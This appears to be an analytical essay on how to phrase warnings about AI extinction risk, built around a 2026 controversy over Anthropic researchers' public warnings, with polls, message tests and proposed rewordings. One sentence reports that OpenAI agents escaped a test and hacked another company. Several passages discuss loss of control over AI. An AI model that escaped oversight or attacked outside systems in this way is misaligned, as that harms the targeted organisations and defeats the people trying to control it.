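Critics of the term "extinction" say it invites disbelief. A dispute in September 2026 showed that people may doubt the speaker's sincerity as well as the risk.

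On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Marks's wording in brackets allows for outcomes that people survive, but doesn't specify that the loss would be permanent.

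Many people who reacted to the warning questioned the researchers' motives. According to Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, some readers took it for self-promotion, a campaign for regulation or a way to boost AI companies' share prices. Others thought that anyone who really believed the warning would be bombing data centres rather than posting online. None of the reported reactions suggest that people thought the researchers meant a merely serious problem.

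Coxon had a good answer to the charge about share prices. He says in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. Hubinger could not say the same, because he still worked there and the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public. That doesn't make his statement false or insincere, but clearer vocabulary would not reassure a listener who suspected marketing.

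The number caused a separate problem. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. Axios adds that inside an AI lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. People outside hear it as they would an announcement from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The word for the event was clear, but people could still misunderstand what kind of claim the percentage was, much as they did with the 30% chance of rain.

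*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post got over 100 million views within days. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his announcement got roughly 1 million. The plainer wording of Coxon's warning may have helped, but much else had changed. Hubinger's support gave the story more weight, and most of the public had turned against data centres. OpenAI's agents had also escaped a test and hacked another company that summer.

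Lichtenberg also warns against treating how widely a claim has spread as evidence that it is true. People may find a claim more plausible just because they see it everywhere.

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. These reactions suggest that plain language can get a warning onto the political agenda, but they don't show that "existential risk" would have failed to do so that week.

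### Using "catastrophic" or "extreme"

Few people have published a case for these milder words, although many seem to use them for strategic reasons. MIRI's communications manager reports hearing similar advice from several people, who said that political success requires being pragmatic, staying within the range of acceptable opinion and not losing credibility by seeming weird.

"Catastrophic risk" also fits existing policy because California and New York have defined it in law. Officials can look up what it covers and what companies must do about it. But a few remarks in Nathan and Hyams's interviews suggest that even "global catastrophic risk" may be too strong for some officials.

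The most detailed argument for milder wording comes from a friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047, a California AI bill that more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that an even weaker version might have become law.

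Soares drew the opposite conclusion, citing Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance. Cruz had said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and Vance had said that it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Soares took this to show that politicians thought such bills were about an ordinary industry. A bill that asks for annual reports is also a strange response to a threat to everyone's life, so listeners might reasonably doubt that its authors believed in the threat.

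Soares admits that the bill's history fits both explanations. The politicians' remarks don't show which is right either, because a senator can understand a warning about extinction and still worry more about China. Vance later seemed to do roughly this. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

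The definitions give more support to the objection that "catastrophic" blurs the claim. California's threshold is just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a legislator could agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk without considering extinction. Critch describes a similar problem with "AI safety". Around 2015, researchers who worried about extinction began using the phrase as a euphemism because it was hard to talk about bad outcomes from AI at all. This helped make the subject respectable but left people unsure what it covered. By 2020 Critch had often heard people say that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", which would confuse anyone who considers preventing crashes part of safety.

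Another disadvantage of "extreme" is that people often pair it with "unlikely". Soares gives "In some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk" as an example of bad wording for a speaker who thinks the danger is substantial. Another commenter on the essay points out that people regularly hear that they should worry about something improbable because the consequences would be huge, and have learned to ignore such claims. "Unlikely but extreme" is still accurate, though, for someone who thinks the chance is tiny.

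### Starting with harms people can already see

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children, partly because existential risk had the lowest average score in their message test. In their theory of how this would lead to regulation, politicians listen mainly to lobbyists and other insiders when the public pays little attention to an issue. AI ranks low among the problems people consider important, but it affects things they care about a great deal. Campaigns about those things could create what the team calls "policy demand", which governments might meet with broader rules on AI.

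The team argues that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This gives the argument some support, but people may have been searching for rules on chatbots, not on superintelligence.

In a footnote, the researchers discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed public opinion. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract to its audience, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a vivid example might make extinction from AI less abstract too.

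A second experiment also favours present harms, but not the same ones. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. It measured how willing people were to act after they had read about one of several harms from AI. The essay gives these scores:

| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
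|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. Jobs came first in the American test by Trippenbach and colleagues but well behind the environment in the British one. These results may not conflict, because the American test had no environmental messages. Extinction came last in both studies, which makes it more likely that messages about extinction do little to get the general public to act.

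The founder also compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew around 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition that got over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre project in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison is less useful because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest.

A poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken before Coxon's post, supports the broader point that belief isn't enough. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of voters held the first view without naming AI, about 2% must have done both. The shares naming AI were then:

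- among voters who thought extinction likely: 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%
- among all other voters: 4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5%

The published figures are rounded, so there may be no real difference. A voter can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first, so "don't care" is too strong. But expecting extinction apparently did little to make voters prioritize AI.

Neither experiment shows whether people won over by one AI issue go on to support action on others. A parent might join a campaign about chatbots, get the law they wanted and stop campaigning. Soares makes this objection, arguing that measures against deepfakes, or even bioterrorism, are quite different from those needed to stop superintelligence. Soares also thinks it is dishonest for people to lead with issues they consider secondary, and that listeners notice. The charge of dishonesty doesn't apply to someone who leads with jobs because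 they mainly care about jobs.

One PauseAI organiser used to think that people who supported a pause for any reason would eventually accept the extinction argument, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organiser gave up this view after about a year. A Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art had shared PauseAI's material, but this brought in no recruits, and publicity about copyright got little attention. The organiser now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does.

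This experience is a useful warning about recruitment, but it doesn't quite test whether support carries over. The artists never joined, so nobody could find out whether they would have come to worry about extinction. They may also have had little interest in a pause if what they wanted was payment for their work.

Organisers disagree about the risk of losing sight of extinction. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs an AI risk group, says extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The commentator Anton Leicht replies that a movement that takes up everyone's grievances could end up dropping existential risk. Child safety laws and data centre bans can attract support without being good policy on extinction. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes how little striking Hollywood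 writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who study superhuman AI have in common.

The founder's best example of a law outgrowing the case that inspired it is Britain's Online Safety Act. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped bring about broad rules for online platforms, which the government later extended to AI chatbots. But the new duties still concern harm to a service's users, and a rule against building superintelligence would be a much bigger step.

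Data centres may be an exception. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, according to the same essay. Advanced AI needs data centres, so people who object only to noise and electricity bills could slow its development without thinking about extinction. But a company that loses a site in one town may build in another.

### Dropping the subject of extinction

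Some critics think the problem is talk of extinction itself, whichever words communicators use. Writing for the group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that such talk serves AI companies. Whereas tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm, AI companies, on this account, draw attention to possible future disasters, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

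Kayser-Bril's evidence begins in 2023, when AI executives warned of extinction while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. That September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated their warning and seconds later praised voluntary rules designed by the industry. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

This order of events fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since ordinary lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States could also explain the weakening. Kayser-Bril attributes the 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a nonprofit published it and many signatories were academics. Laws that mention catastrophic risk have also imposed new duties on AI companies, though perhaps lighter ones than critics wanted.

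In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that headlines about extinction distract the public from present harms. This is a good reply to one version of the criticism, but it doesn't answer Kayser-Bril's complaint about politicians, who have limited time to pass laws and may be distracted even if voters aren't.

Other critics object that the warning doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about future AI that could improve itself, but GDN Online reports that he didn't explain how such systems might wipe people out. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) does describe two broad paths: people use powerful AI as a weapon, or they lose control of it. A legislator would need to know which path a warning refers to, because restricting who can use a system might help with the first but do little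 about the second.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon named no project to shut down and proposed no law. Forlini thinks such warnings are more likely to cause anxiety than change. Politicians proposed treaties and bans within two days, which is some evidence against this, although at least one of them, Bernie Sanders, was already working on legislation.

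Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, wants speakers to say which AI they mean. Newport thinks Hubinger was talking about agents that run for days without supervision, have hacking tools and lack the usual safety checks, and says companies should stop racing to make these more powerful. This would give a legislator something fairly definite to restrict. But this more specific warning probably describes a different danger from the one Hubinger meant, since these agents already exist and Hubinger was worried about future ones.

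### One sentence rewritten three ways

The table gives a version of the sentence "Advanced AI poses an existential risk" for each of the three approaches that keep some kind of warning, with what each version gains and loses. No one has tested these sentences, so the entries are guesses based on evidence about similar terms.

| New sentence | What a listener could repeat | What they could mistake | What a legislator could draft |
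|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause human extinction. | "AI could kill everyone." | They might think today's chatbots could do it, or that survival in any form would be fine. | A ban on developing superintelligence |
| Advanced AI poses a catastrophic risk. | "AI could cause a catastrophe." | They might imagine a large cyberattack from which the country recovers. | Safety plans and accident reports, with a threshold for deaths or damage |
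| AI is already harming children and threatening jobs. | A story about a child or a local employer | They might think these harms are the whole problem. | Limits on companion chatbots for under-18s, or help for people who lose their jobs |

The sentence about extinction stays closest to the original meaning but is the hardest to turn into law, because a drafter has to decide which systems to ban. The sentence about children and jobs is the easiest. California has already passed a law on companion chatbots, and two US senators have proposed banning them for minors. But the sentence about children and jobs makes a different claim, which a lawmaker could accept completely while still thinking that extinction from AI is science fiction.

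A speaker with a little more time could answer several of the objections by saying, "Companies are trying to build AI that is far smarter than people, and they don't know how to control it. Some of their own researchers think it could kill everyone, or leave the survivors permanently powerless. We want a law that stops them from building it until they can show that it's safe." This wording covers how the disaster might happen, who is worried, the possibility of powerless survivors, which "extinction" leaves out, and what the speaker wants. But it is much harder to repeat, and a listener may remember only "kill everyone". Someone who wants accident reports rather than a ban would need a different last sentence.
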